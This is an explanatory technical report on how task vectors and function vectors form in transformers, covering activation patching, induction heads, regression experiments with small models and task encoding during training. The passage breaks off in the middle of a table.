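# How task vectors form while a transformer is trained

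## What a task vector is and how researchers test for one

A task vector is a list of numbers that represents a task inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. When researchers insert it at the right point in the network, the model does the task even without instructions or examples in its prompt. Two groups described such vectors in 2023 while studying in-context learning, in which a model uses examples in its prompt to do a task, without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

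Given the prompt "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Egypt →", a good language model continues with "Cairo", even though the prompt never uses the word "capital". To do so, the model has to infer the latent task, which is the rule that links inputs to outputs, here "country to capital". The solved pairs are the demonstrations, and "Egypt" is the query. Without the demonstrations, the prompt is just "Egypt →", a zero-shot prompt, and the arrow could mean almost anything. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that LLaMA 13B, a language model from Meta, named the capital 17% of the time with zero-shot prompts of this kind and 86% of the time with demonstrations.

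### Inside the transformer

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies a position. The network then works through a stack of layers, 40 of them in LLaMA 13B and 28 in GPT-J, a smaller open model. At every position, after every layer, it holds a vector with several thousand entries. That vector is the hidden state. Each layer adds something to the hidden state it receives, which Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write for the last position as

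$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of a small network that works on one position at a time, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head brings in a weighted mix of what the positions up to the current one hold. So attention heads brought any information about France and Paris into the hidden state at the last arrow. After the final layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

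Training takes many steps. At each step, the model makes predictions on a batch of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. Developers sometimes save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to see what the model could do at each stage.

### Activation patching

Both 2023 methods depend on activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as replacing some of a network's internal values during one run with values saved from a run on a different input, then seeing how the output changes. It is also called causal tracing and interchange intervention, among other names.

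*PatchLens* (2026) illustrates activation patching with two prompts and three runs. In the first run, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the experimenter saves the hidden states. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the hidden state at one layer and one position with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that hidden state was enough to produce the change in that context. If the answer doesn't change, either the information was elsewhere or the rest of the prompt outweighed it.

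### Copying a hidden state: the method of Hendel and colleagues

Hendel and colleagues suspected that in-context learning splits into two stages. The lower layers would compress the demonstrations into a vector, and the upper layers would apply that vector to the query. An ordinary run cannot confirm this. The hidden state at the last arrow may already have absorbed the query, in which case it could hold the answer instead of the task, and the upper layers can still look back at the demonstrations. Their procedure blocks both routes:

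1. Run the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, say "Peru →", and save the hidden state at the last arrow after some layer $L$.
2. Run "Egypt →" with no demonstrations, and overwrite the hidden state at its arrow, after the same layer $L$, with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the answer is "Cairo".
4. Repeat for different choices of $L$ on a separate set of queries, and keep the layer that works best.

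The vector is computed with a dummy query, so it contains no information about Egypt, and the bare prompt has no demonstrations, so the upper layers can get the task only from the vector. Across 18 tasks and seven open models, the transplanted vectors preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models had with demonstrations, while zero-shot prompts alone reached only 10–20%. The best layer was at a similar intermediate depth in all the models. On country to capital, LLaMA 13B scored 84% with the vector and 86% with demonstrations. Some results were much worse than the averages. Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, translated English into Spanish with 76% accuracy from demonstrations but only 26% from the vector.

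In a second experiment, Hendel and colleagues showed a model demonstrations of one task and injected the vector of another to see which determined the output. With "next letter" in the prompt and "to uppercase" in the vector, the model wrote the uppercase letter 77% of the time. With past tense in the prompt and gerund in the vector, it wrote the gerund 95% of the time. The vector mostly determined the output, even though the upper layers still had access to the demonstrations.

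### Summing attention heads: the method of Todd and colleagues

Todd and colleagues first averaged the hidden state at the last token over many antonym prompts and added the average to a zero-shot run of GPT-J at layer 12. The model produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. This suggested that the average contained a task signal mixed with a lot of other material, so they looked for the attention heads that supply that signal.

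For each head they first computed its average output $\bar a^t_{\ell j}$ over correct prompts for task $t$. Next they shuffled the labels, giving prompts like "France → Tokyo, Japan → Lima, Egypt →", from which no rule follows. They ran the model on such a prompt $\tilde p$, replaced the output of a single head with its average from the correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rose:

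$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^t_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

CIE stands for causal indirect effect, and $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability the model gives to $y$. Researchers average the effect over prompts and tasks and rank all the heads by this average, which later work calls a function-vector score. The top-ranked heads are the function-vector heads, which number ten of the 448 heads in GPT-J and more in larger models. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task, $v_t = \sum \bar a^t_{\ell j}$. The same heads are used for every task, so function vectors differ only because the heads' average outputs do.

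Researchers use a function vector by adding it to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way through the network's layers. Over six tasks, this raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, while adding a plain average of hidden states raised it to 9.5%. Llama 2 70B's accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8% with function vectors. These figures count only queries that the model already answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. Function vectors also work in prompts very different from the ones they came from. Given 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced the antonym of x 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. Adding the vector in late layers has little effect, which suggests that it triggers further computation rather than simply producing the answer directly.

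A function vector is thus one kind of task vector, built from selected parts of the hidden state. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, point out that adding a function vector keeps the earlier contents of the hidden state, whereas the Hendel procedure overwrites them. They suggest this as one possible reason transplanted hidden states worked better than function vectors in the later layers of the two models they tested.

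Both vectors differ from the "task vector" of model editing. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues coined the term in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) for the difference between two sets of weights, $\tau = \theta_{\mathrm{ft}} - \theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$, where $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$ are a model's weights before extra training on a task and $\theta_{\mathrm{ft}}$ are its weights afterwards. Adding $\tau$ to a model's weights changes the model for every prompt. Hendel and colleagues knowingly reused the name for a vector that forms while a model with fixed weights reads a prompt.

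### Induction heads

In GPT-J, the function-vector heads attend mostly to the outputs of the demonstrations, such as Paris and Tokyo. This resembles the behaviour of induction heads, which researchers had identified earlier. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on sequences of the form [A][B]…[A]. At the second A, the head attends to the B that followed the first A and raises the score of B as the next token.

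The simplest version takes two layers. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes a head in the first layer that merges each item and the label beside it into one position. A head in the second layer can then match the current item against the merged pairs and copy the label it finds. These two heads can finish "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, France →". They cannot finish the Egypt prompt by copying, because "Cairo" does not appear in that prompt.

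Olsson and colleagues nevertheless argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally. Part of the disagreement that followed comes from how they measured in-context learning: they compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) propose calling that quantity the token-loss difference, and they reserve "in-context learning" for doing a task from examples, as this report does. A model may well predict later tokens better for reasons unrelated to a demonstrated task.

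### The formal test

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, turned the Hendel procedure into a definition. Let $f$ be the task, $M$ the model, and $P^D = [x_1, f(x_1), \dots, x_k, f(x_k)]$ a prompt of demonstrations that does not contain the test query. An extraction method $g$ picks one internal vector from the model's run on that prompt, $\tau = g(M(P^D))$. With $\ell$ as the measure of error, three results on a new input $x$ then need comparing:

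- zero-shot: $\ell(f(x), M([x]))$
- in context: $\ell(f(x), M([x_1, f(x_1), \dots, x_k, f(x_k), x]))$
- task vector prompting, where $\tau$ goes into a prompt that holds only the query: $\ell(f(x), M([x]; \tau))$

The vector counts as a task vector for $f$ if task vector prompting beats the zero-shot result and comes close to the in-context result. The definition sets no threshold for "close". LLaMA 13B on capitals scores 17% zero-shot, 84% with the vector and 86% in context, which clearly meets both conditions. Pythia 2.8B on English to Spanish scores 10%, 26% and 76%, so the vector beats the zero-shot result but falls far short of the in-context result.

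When a model in training fails the test, the cause may be the extraction method, which can use the wrong layer or the wrong token. Yang and colleagues therefore search all the layers for the one that gives the lowest average error. There is also no gap for the test to measure if the model has not yet learned to use demonstrations at all, because its zero-shot and in-context results are then about equal.

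### Readable, causal, sufficient

Three claims about a hidden state are easily confused but need separate evidence: that an observer can read the task from it, that it causes the model to do the task, and that this one vector carries everything the task needs.

Reading usually means training a simple classifier to guess the task from the hidden state, or checking whether the most similar hidden states come from the same task, which is the idea behind a score called task decodability. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) compared reading with patching in Google's Gemma 3 models, using prompts laid out as questions and answers. Their classifier identified the task almost perfectly from nearly every formatting token, including the letter Q and the line breaks. But when they patched these tokens into zero-shot prompts, only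 the colon just before the answer reliably gave a vector that transferred the task. With the others, accuracy on most tasks stayed near zero.

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, found a starker gap in the 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B. At the last token of the demonstrations, a classifier identified the task with 100% accuracy at the layers they probed. Replacing the hidden state there with one from another task switched the model's behaviour in 0% of cases at every layer they tried. Replacing the hidden states of all the demonstration tokens at once, at layer 8, switched the task in 96% of cases for their best pair of tasks. When they replaced only those of the demonstrations' output tokens, the average over 56 pairs was 16.7%. The title is too broad, however. Cheng and Zhang tried single replacements at the end of the demonstrations and at the start of the query, while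 Hendel and colleagues patched the arrow right before the answer, where one vector did override a conflicting prompt. The experiment does show that a classifier can read the task perfectly from a position where replacing the hidden state alone doesn't change the task.

An added vector can also make a model do a task when the logit lens can't read the correct answer from the hidden states of any layer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found this in ten of the 72 combinations of task and model it examined. The logit lens feeds an intermediate hidden state straight into the model's final output step. It looks only for the answer, so the task might still be recognisable from the hidden states. A more flexible decoder also recovered the information in five of the ten cases.

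Sufficiency is the hardest claim to establish. Hendel and colleagues noted that they had studied simple tasks with one-token answers, "where a single task vector suffices". *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested both 2023 methods on newer models and harder tasks. On Llama 3.1 8B, a transplanted hidden state scored 88% on converting text to uppercase, compared with 100% for in-context learning. On reversing a sequence, it scored 6%, compared with 48% for in-context learning. The extraction method also matters. When Qwen3 8B had to remove duplicates from a sequence, the Hendel method scored 9%, the function vector 57% and in-context learning 77%.

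Xiong and colleagues did better on reversal, reaching 52%, with an intervention that acts at many positions and varies with the input. In Qwen3 4B, restricting that intervention to the fixed words of the prompt template cut reversal from 39% to 8% but left uppercase at 100%. Apparently the model spreads the information it needs for reversal across the input tokens, so no single transplanted state can supply it. Vectors fall short on other tasks too. Li and colleagues found two counting tasks on which vectors taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of the in-context accuracy. Yanaka and Yamamoto found that vectors could make a model pick out the negating word in a sentence (80–90% accuracy) but did much worse at making it mark which words that word negates (0–50%). These results weaken the claim that a vector is sufficient for a task, but not the claim that it affects behaviour, because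 a vector that carries only part of a task is still a cause of what the model does.

### Three meanings of "emerges"

Papers on task vectors use the word "emerges" for three different processes, sometimes within a few pages. A task vector can emerge across a model's layers. In a three-layer model that Yang and colleagues trained, the hidden states of different tasks begin to form separate clusters after the second layer. A task vector can also emerge over the examples in a prompt. Li and colleagues found that on 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors extracted after more demonstrations restored more accuracy. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) conjectures that the vector arises as a weighted sum of the demonstrations. These first two processes take place while a trained model reads a single prompt, with its weights fixed.

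A transformer with random initial weights has no task vector to extract, so if one can be extracted later, it formed through changes to the weights during training. To track when it forms, researchers need to run the same test on successive checkpoints, using the same tasks and number of demonstrations. They also need to search for the best layer again at each checkpoint, since the vector may move to a different layer.

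## Regression experiments: which small transformers end training with a usable task vector

It is hard to find out what causes task vectors to form in large language models because their training data is vast and mostly undisclosed. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks. They varied the prompt format, the size of the network and the reach of its attention, then tested the trained models with task vector prompting. The models learned to do the tasks from examples under a wide range of settings, but only some had a working task vector.

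### The tasks and the model

Each family of tasks has a fixed formula with hidden constants that change from prompt to prompt. Those constants are the latent task.

- Linear regression: $f(x) = w^\top x$. The input $x$ is a list of six random numbers, and the output is their sum after multiplying each by a hidden weight from $w$.
- Sinusoidal regression: $f(x) = \sin(w^\top x)$, with $x$ and $w$ as before.
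- Discrete token offset: $f(x) = (a \times x + b) \bmod C$. The input is one of $C = 1000$ tokens, $a$ is 1, 2 or 3, and $b$ is 0, 1 or 2. "Mod" means keeping the remainder after division by $C$.

Some families need more examples than others to identify the task. The linear outputs contain no noise, so six examples are normally enough to determine the six weights exactly, but five are not. Token offset has only nine possible tasks, and a single example usually identifies the right one. For example, if 17 maps to 36, then $a = 2$ and $b = 2$, because no other allowed pair gives 36.

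The base model was a scaled-down GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with three layers, four attention heads per layer and an embedding size of 64 (the number of entries in each hidden state). Yang and colleagues trained it for 300,000 steps, each on 256 freshly generated prompts, for a total of 76.8 million prompts. Each prompt held up to 63 examples, and the model had to predict the next output after each one, so it trained on short prompts as well as long ones. In the regression tasks every prompt had a new $w$, so the model could not rely on memorising a list of tasks.

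Prompts in the main experiments began with a placeholder token, $z$, followed by the examples and then the query, $x_{\text{test}}$. In each example, the input $x_i$ was followed directly by its output $f(x_i)$. To test for a task vector, Yang and colleagues took the hidden state at one of the outputs and pasted it over the placeholder's hidden state at the same layer in the bare prompt $[z, x_{\text{test}}]$. The vector therefore comes before the query, so attention has to carry it to the query's position. Hendel and colleagues instead paste the vector over the hidden state at the arrow after the query.

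### A vector that needs fifty prompts

On linear regression, the base model had a mean squared error of about 0.25 with task vector prompting, compared with about 1.2 for guessing without any information about the task.

The task vector seems to carry some of the exact weights of $w$ as well as its rough direction. Yang and colleagues drew $w$ by picking one of six directions (a weight of 1 in one place and 0 elsewhere) and adding Gaussian noise to every weight. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the best guess made without the prompt has an expected error of $5/6 + 6\sigma^2$, which is 1.2 for $\sigma = 1/4$. (They give 1/4 as the variance, but that would put the error at 2.3, so they probably meant the standard deviation.) A predictor given only the direction would still have an expected error of $6\sigma^2 = 0.375$, and the vector's error was lower than that.

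The figure of 0.25 depends on using 50 prompts for each $w$, all with different inputs. With one prompt, task vector prompting did no better than guessing. It improved steadily with 2, 5, 10 and 50 prompts, but at 50 it was still slightly worse than in-context learning. Yang and colleagues attribute this to $w$ being continuous, which means two tasks can be almost identical and hard to tell apart from one prompt. They don't say how they combine the 50 prompts. Their formula uses the prompts only to choose the best layer, but their remark that more prompts give "more concentrated" vectors suggests that they take an average.

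Either way, this is a weaker kind of task vector than those in large language models, where Hendel and colleagues could extract a working vector from one set of demonstrations. In a normal run, the small model also answers well from just one prompt, so it must be using something that a transplant from one position doesn't preserve. When Yang and colleagues added TVP-loss, a training term that penalises errors made in task vector prompting, the same three-layer design needed only five prompts to match its in-context accuracy, so the network's size is not the obstacle.

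### Prompt format

Yang and colleagues compared three prompt formats: a placeholder followed by alternating inputs and outputs, the $x \rightarrow y$ format that Hendel and colleagues used, and a format with both a placeholder and arrows. Only the first format produced a vector that did better than guessing.

The extraction method doesn't explain why the plain format yielded a task vector and the two arrow formats didn't. Four methods gave this same result: copying the hidden state, adding the difference between it and the hidden state from a bare prompt, adding only the main direction of that difference, and learning a mixture across all layers. In the $x \rightarrow y$ format, the hidden states at the arrows were nearly the same for different tasks, so there was little to extract.

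Hendel and colleagues found their vectors at the arrow. Yang and colleagues suggest that a large language model has learned from its training text what an arrow means, so it can use the arrow as a place to gather information about the task. A model trained from scratch starts without that knowledge, and it doesn't need the arrow to separate inputs from outputs because they always come in the same order. The arrow only gives it some extra computation.

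That may explain why there is no usable task vector at the arrow, but not why adding arrows also removes it from the output positions. Yang and colleagues took the hidden states at the outputs in both the plain and combined formats, and found nothing usable in the combined one. The result doesn't hold for every kind of transformer. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, small models with a simplified, linear form of attention did form task vectors at the arrow after training on prompts made of input, arrow and output.

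### Depth and the number of examples

Yang and colleagues then varied the number of layers from three to eight and the number of weights $d$ in $w$ from four to nine, keeping the embedding size at 64. Vectors were strongest in models with three to five layers and on tasks with four to seven weights. With $d = 6$, the three-layer model had the clearest vector. At five or six layers, no single layer held a vector that did much better than guessing on average. Vectors from an ordinarily trained eight-layer model also performed close to chance.

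Averaging over prompts of different lengths obscures a vector that exists only briefly. With $d = 6$ and five layers, the model did have a working vector for the first few examples in a prompt, but it then faded. With $d = 7$, models of four, five and six layers all had a vector that was clearest at around the fourth example and then fell to chance level. Yang and colleagues describe the vector as most distinct just before the in-context error levels off. They suggest that the model first holds the task in a compact form and then spreads it across the context as more examples arrive. Large models don't show this decline in the same way. In Li and colleagues' Gemma 3 experiments, more demonstrations gave better vectors on most tasks.

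Depth alone does not rule out a task vector. The models in Yan, Yang and Zhong's *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) included a 16-layer transformer trained on regression with six weights. The training prompts came from a finite list of weight vectors, so tasks repeated. For familiar tasks, the hidden states lay close to mixtures of learned vectors, one for each training task. For new tasks, the models could rely on statistics of the prompt, which they held in a nearly separate part of hidden-state space. Yan and colleagues define a task vector by averaging hidden states over long prompts, which is a looser requirement than a successful transplant into a bare prompt. Still, their result raises the possibility that the deeper models of Yang and colleagues lacked a task vector partly because no task repeated during training.

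### Which layer holds the vector

In the three-layer model, the best layer was almost always the second. In the six-layer model trained on the sinusoidal task, the third was best. Yang's dissertation, *Internal Representations, Computation, and Efficiency in Transformers* (2026), gives the same layer for a modified version of that task, $f(x) = \sin(0.5\,w^\top x + b)$. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the best layer depends on the task. Once a model has found $w$, linear regression requires only one multiplication, while the sinusoidal task also requires the sine.

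This comparison is weak because depth changed along with the task. In a three-layer model, the second layer is both the middle layer and the last one where a vector can have any effect. At six layers, linear regression had no reliable vector, so there was no position to compare with that of the sinusoidal vector.

For token offset, Yang and colleagues probably mean the same layer when they name the fifth layer as the most frequent choice in their text and "the last layer" in a figure caption. A vector pasted over the placeholder after the final layer could not change the answer, because no later attention step could carry it to the query. The latest useful position is therefore after the second-to-last layer, which is the fifth if this model had six layers like the sinusoidal one. Elsewhere in the paper, they call the seventh of eight layers the last. In the dissertation, Yang's plot for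 the three-layer model likewise shows only the input and the first two layers as candidates.

### Embedding size and the least-squares shortcut

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of width by training models of four, six and eight layers with embedding sizes of 64 and 256. The wider models had weaker task vectors in both kinds of regression but clearer ones in token offset.

They explain the regression result by a shortcut: a larger model can approximate the least-squares solution directly and has no need to store the task along the way. Least squares is the standard method for fitting a linear formula to data. With the example inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the example outputs in a vector $y$, its prediction for the query is

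$$\hat y_{\text{test}} = x_{\text{test}}^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y$$

provided that the prompt has enough examples for the inverse to exist. There are two ways to work through this product. Starting from the right, $(X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y$ gives $\hat w$, an estimate of the hidden weights, and the query comes in only at the end. A network that worked this way would hold the task somewhere before using it, and a transplant might capture it. Starting from the left, $x_{\text{test}}^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top$ gives one number per example, which sets how much that example's output counts for this particular query. The prediction is then a weighted sum of the outputs. The answer is identical, but $\hat w$ never appears. Yang and colleagues do not say which route their models take, and the algebra shows only that a model can solve the task without ever writing it down.

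Attention is well suited to the second route because it already computes weighted sums of the values at earlier positions. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, point out that attention has almost the same form as kernel regression, a method that predicts an output by comparing the query with known examples. But computing the exact least-squares weights requires inverting a matrix. Yang notes in the dissertation that this takes a transformer more layers and heads than multiplying matrices, which fits the idea that only larger models can use the shortcut.

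Token offset has no obvious equivalent. The model works with 1000 separate tokens, not numbers it can multiply, and it has to map one token to another according to $a$ and $b$. Yang and colleagues suppose that this forces the model to store the task. If so, a wider hidden state gives it more room to represent the nine tasks separately.

Yang and colleagues offer the shortcut as a likely explanation, but it remains a hypothesis because they did not look inside the wider models for a least-squares computation. The two kinds of task also differ in more than their arithmetic, since token offset has nine recurring tasks and regression has a continuous range of them.

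### Restricting what the model can look back at

The experiment that comes closest to testing the shortcut uses sliding-window attention, in which each position can attend only to itself and a few positions just before it. Yang and colleagues used windows of three, five and seven tokens. A window of three is enough for a running summary, because each output position can combine its own example with the summary at the previous output, and each new input can read that summary. It is far too small for the model to compare a query directly with all the examples.

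The three-layer model had a similar pattern without any restriction. In one of its second-layer attention heads, the input positions attended mainly to the preceding output, while the output positions attended to themselves and to the previous output.

Windowed attention made the task vectors more stable but in-context learning slightly worse. In the five-layer model with $d = 6$, the vector that faded after a few examples under full attention persisted across prompt lengths. Larger windows improved in-context learning but weakened the vectors. Even small windows did not produce a stable vector in every model.

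Part of the loss in accuracy occurs because the model can use too few examples. With a window of three tokens, each layer can reach back at most two tokens, so five layers can reach back ten tokens, or five examples. Solving exactly for six unknown weights requires six examples.

The result fits two explanations, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. Under the shortcut hypothesis, blocking direct comparison with distant examples made the model rely more on a summary that it could pass along. Under a simpler explanation, the model always stores the task, but full attention lets it scatter the pieces over many positions, while the window concentrates them.

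### Doing the task without a vector in one place

The deeper and wider regression models can do the task in context even though no single hidden state transfers it. They may never represent the task, or they may represent it in a form that a transplant at one position doesn't capture.

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence for the second possibility. The study froze a trained regression transformer and trained a small probe network to recover intermediate steps of least squares from its hidden states. The probe could recover $X^\top y$ from about layer 7 and the estimated weights $\hat w$ from about layer 12, which matches the order of the route that starts from the right and passes through $\hat w$. So at least one deep model did contain the task, which counts against the idea that deep models generally skip it. But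 a probe with an extra nonlinear layer did better than a linear one, which suggests that the model encodes the weights nonlinearly. The experiment also doesn't establish that the model uses the information the probe recovers.

Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, found signs that the information is spread across the network. They studied regression transformers with 9.5 million parameters, on which function vectors and another existing method had failed. Their alternative builds a separate vector for each layer:

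$$v_\ell = \sum_j \omega_{\ell j}\, \bar a_{\ell j}$$

The average head outputs $\bar a_{\ell j}$ are the same as those used in a function vector, but each has its own weight $\omega_{\ell j}$. Gradient descent tunes these weights to reduce the error on the query, while the transformer stays frozen. Adding the vectors at every layer worked where the older methods had not.

Saglam and colleagues' test was easier than task vector prompting in one respect, because it kept the examples in the prompt. They used prompts longer than any in training, on which the model's in-context learning normally breaks down, and checked whether the vectors restored it. Their result shows that many heads together can supply a useful signal, but not that this signal could replace the examples.

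Having the task in one place also doesn't necessarily make a model perform better. Mittal and colleagues built transformers in which the query could not attend to the examples and received only a short summary vector computed from them. They compared these models with ordinary transformers that had about as many parameters. On data like the training data, both kinds predicted accurately, and the ordinary ones did slightly better. On unfamiliar data, such as regression queries spread three times as widely as in training, the models with the summary vector were not generally better. Their summaries contained the correct hidden constants, but the part of the network that applied those constants worked poorly on unfamiliar queries.

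Studies of training therefore cannot use in-context accuracy as evidence of a task vector, because a model can learn to perform tasks in context without forming a vector that passes the transplant test. A failed transplant also does not show that the model failed to infer the task, since even a search over every layer can miss a task representation that is split between several layers or positions.

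### What finished models cannot show

Yang and colleagues describe vectors that emerge "during training", but they mainly compare models after training has ended. Their comparisons show which settings leave a model with a usable vector, not when the vector appears. A six-layer model without a usable vector after 300,000 steps may never have formed one, or may have formed one early and lost it as it learned to solve least squares directly. Only checkpoints from the same run could distinguish these possibilities. Other researchers have used checkpoints to follow a model through training on a related problem, sparse regression with hidden bases.

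## Concept encoding and decoding: how tasks separate inside a small transformer as it trains

In sparse regression, only a few "active" inputs affect the output, and a model needs far fewer examples when the active inputs are already known. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) trained a small transformer on such problems and examined it at several stages of training. The hidden states for different sets of active inputs moved apart, and the model's errors fell at about the same times.

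Han and colleagues explain task vectors through two abilities that a model learns together. In task encoding, the model maps prompts with different latent tasks to separate regions of its hidden-state space. In task decoding, it applies the procedure that suits the encoded task. The first version of the paper, from December 2024, used "concept" where the published version uses "task".

### The formula behind the account

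The account starts from a standard formula in Bayesian statistics. If $D$ stands for the demonstrations, $x$ for the query, $y$ for the answer and $z$ for the latent task, then

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid D)\, dz$$

The factor $p(z \mid D)$ is the probability of each task given the demonstrations, and $p(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability of each answer if the task were known. The integral averages the answer probabilities over all possible tasks, weighting each task by its probability.

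Suppose a prompt contains "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo" and the query is Turkey. The examples fit both "country to capital", which gives Ankara, and "country to largest city", which gives Istanbul. If the capital task is 90% likely, the best prediction gives Ankara 90% probability and Istanbul 10%. Adding "Australia → Canberra" rules out the largest-city task, so Ankara then gets all the probability.

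Han and colleagues identify $p(z \mid D)$ with encoding and $p(y \mid x, z)$ with decoding. A transformer could make the same predictions without separating the two steps. Mittal and colleagues, who divide the problem in the same way, point out that ordinary transformers have no clear incentive to separate them, so experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

An appendix to the first version gives more formal definitions. An encoding is a mapping $E$ from demonstrations to a hidden state. Decoding requires a simple function $G$ that recovers the task from that hidden state, and it also requires the model to choose its procedure accordingly. The score for $G$ is how often it names the right task:

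$$A(G, z) = P\big(G(E(z, D)) = z\big)$$

In practice, $G$ is a nearest-neighbour classifier, separate from the transformer, that researchers run on saved hidden states. The score therefore measures encoding, although the published version calls it task decodability. The published definition also includes the claim that a model learns the two abilities "simultaneously", which assumes the timing that the experiments are supposed to establish.

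### Four hidden bases

Each prompt in the experiment is a linear regression problem with 16 inputs, only four of which affect the output. Han and colleagues call such a set of four a basis. There are four bases, and they don't overlap (for example, inputs 1–4, 5–8, 9–12 and 13–16). Each prompt uses one basis with new random weights and contains up to 20 slightly noisy examples. Han and colleagues trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2 with 9.5 million parameters for 80,000 steps of 128 prompts each, or about 10 million prompts in total.

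The latent task here is the basis. In the regression experiments of Yang and colleagues, it was the exact set of weights. A model that has recognised the basis still has to work out four weights from the examples, so the formula for this experiment is really

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} p(B_i \mid D)\; p(y \mid x, D, B_i)$$

with $D$ still present in the second factor. Even a perfect encoding of the basis would not let the model answer a query without examples.

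This design makes it possible to tell from the model's errors whether it has found the basis. Without noise, four examples are enough to solve for the four unknown weights if the basis is known, while a model that treats all 16 weights as unknown may need up to 16. But the model has to infer the basis from the same examples, and any of the four bases can fit four examples exactly. A fifth example rules out the wrong bases, so five are enough to determine both the basis and the weights.

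A calculation shows how different the error curves should be. Suppose a predictor considers $d$ candidate weights and chooses the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit the $n$ examples seen so far. If the inputs and the active weights have variance 1, its expected squared error is $4(1 - n/d)$ until $n$ reaches $d$, and zero from then on.

| Examples seen | Basis known ($d=4$) | One basis ruled out ($d=12$) | Nothing known ($d=16$) |
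|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over 20 predictions | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

A predictor that doesn't know the basis can beat the last column if it uses the fact that most weights are zero. The standard method is LASSO, which fits the examples while penalising the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Its errors still fall more slowly than those of a predictor that knows the basis.

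### Three points in training

Han and colleagues compared the error curves and the hidden states at three points, which mark three stages in the fall of the error:

1. At the first point, the hidden states of different bases lay together. The model's errors resembled those of a 16-dimensional weighted LASSO, a version with different penalties for different weights.
2. At the second point, one basis, $B_1$, had its own cluster. The model had begun to switch to four-dimensional regression for it, while $B_2$, $B_3$ and $B_4$ still shared a cluster.
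3. At the third point, all four bases had separate clusters, and the model solved each with four-dimensional regression.

The clusters come from UMAP, which maps vectors with many entries to two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours close together. Han and colleagues applied it to hidden states at the output of the twentieth example, after layer 5, with 100 prompts per basis. Before layer 5, they saw no clear separation at any stage.

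The error on $B_1$ dropped abruptly around epoch 10 (an epoch is a fixed stretch of training). The errors on the other three bases fell together in two smaller steps, around epochs 10 and 40. The table suggests that the first of these steps happened because a model that can recognise $B_1$ can also tell when a prompt does not use it, which leaves 12 candidate weights instead of 16. By this rough calculation, the average error would fall from 1.7 to 0.5 on $B_1$ and from 1.7 to 1.3 on the other bases.

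Han and colleagues use "algorithm" to mean a class of statistical methods, which they identify from the error curve. The curve shows how much each example reduces the model's error, but different computations can produce the same curve. Four-dimensional regression on $B_1$ and on $B_2$ could also be one procedure that the model applies to different inputs.

During peer review, Han and colleagues looked for separate mechanisms by removing attention heads one at a time and measuring how much the error rose on each basis. They posted the results on a web page for *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. In layer 5, one head corresponded to one basis and another head to a different basis. They take this as direct evidence of four structurally distinct algorithms. But layer 5 is also where the bases first separate clearly, so these heads may detect a basis, or select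 its inputs, for a regression step that all four bases share.

### Swapping one basis for another

Separate clusters show that an observer can read the basis from the hidden states. To test whether the model uses this information, Han and colleagues ran the model on prompts from one basis and replaced the hidden states after layer 5 with average hidden states from another basis. As a control, they also used the average from the same basis. They did this at the second and third points in training.

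| Average inserted | Effect at the second point | Effect at the third point |
|---|---|---|
| From the same basis | Error slightly lower or unchanged | Error clearly lower |
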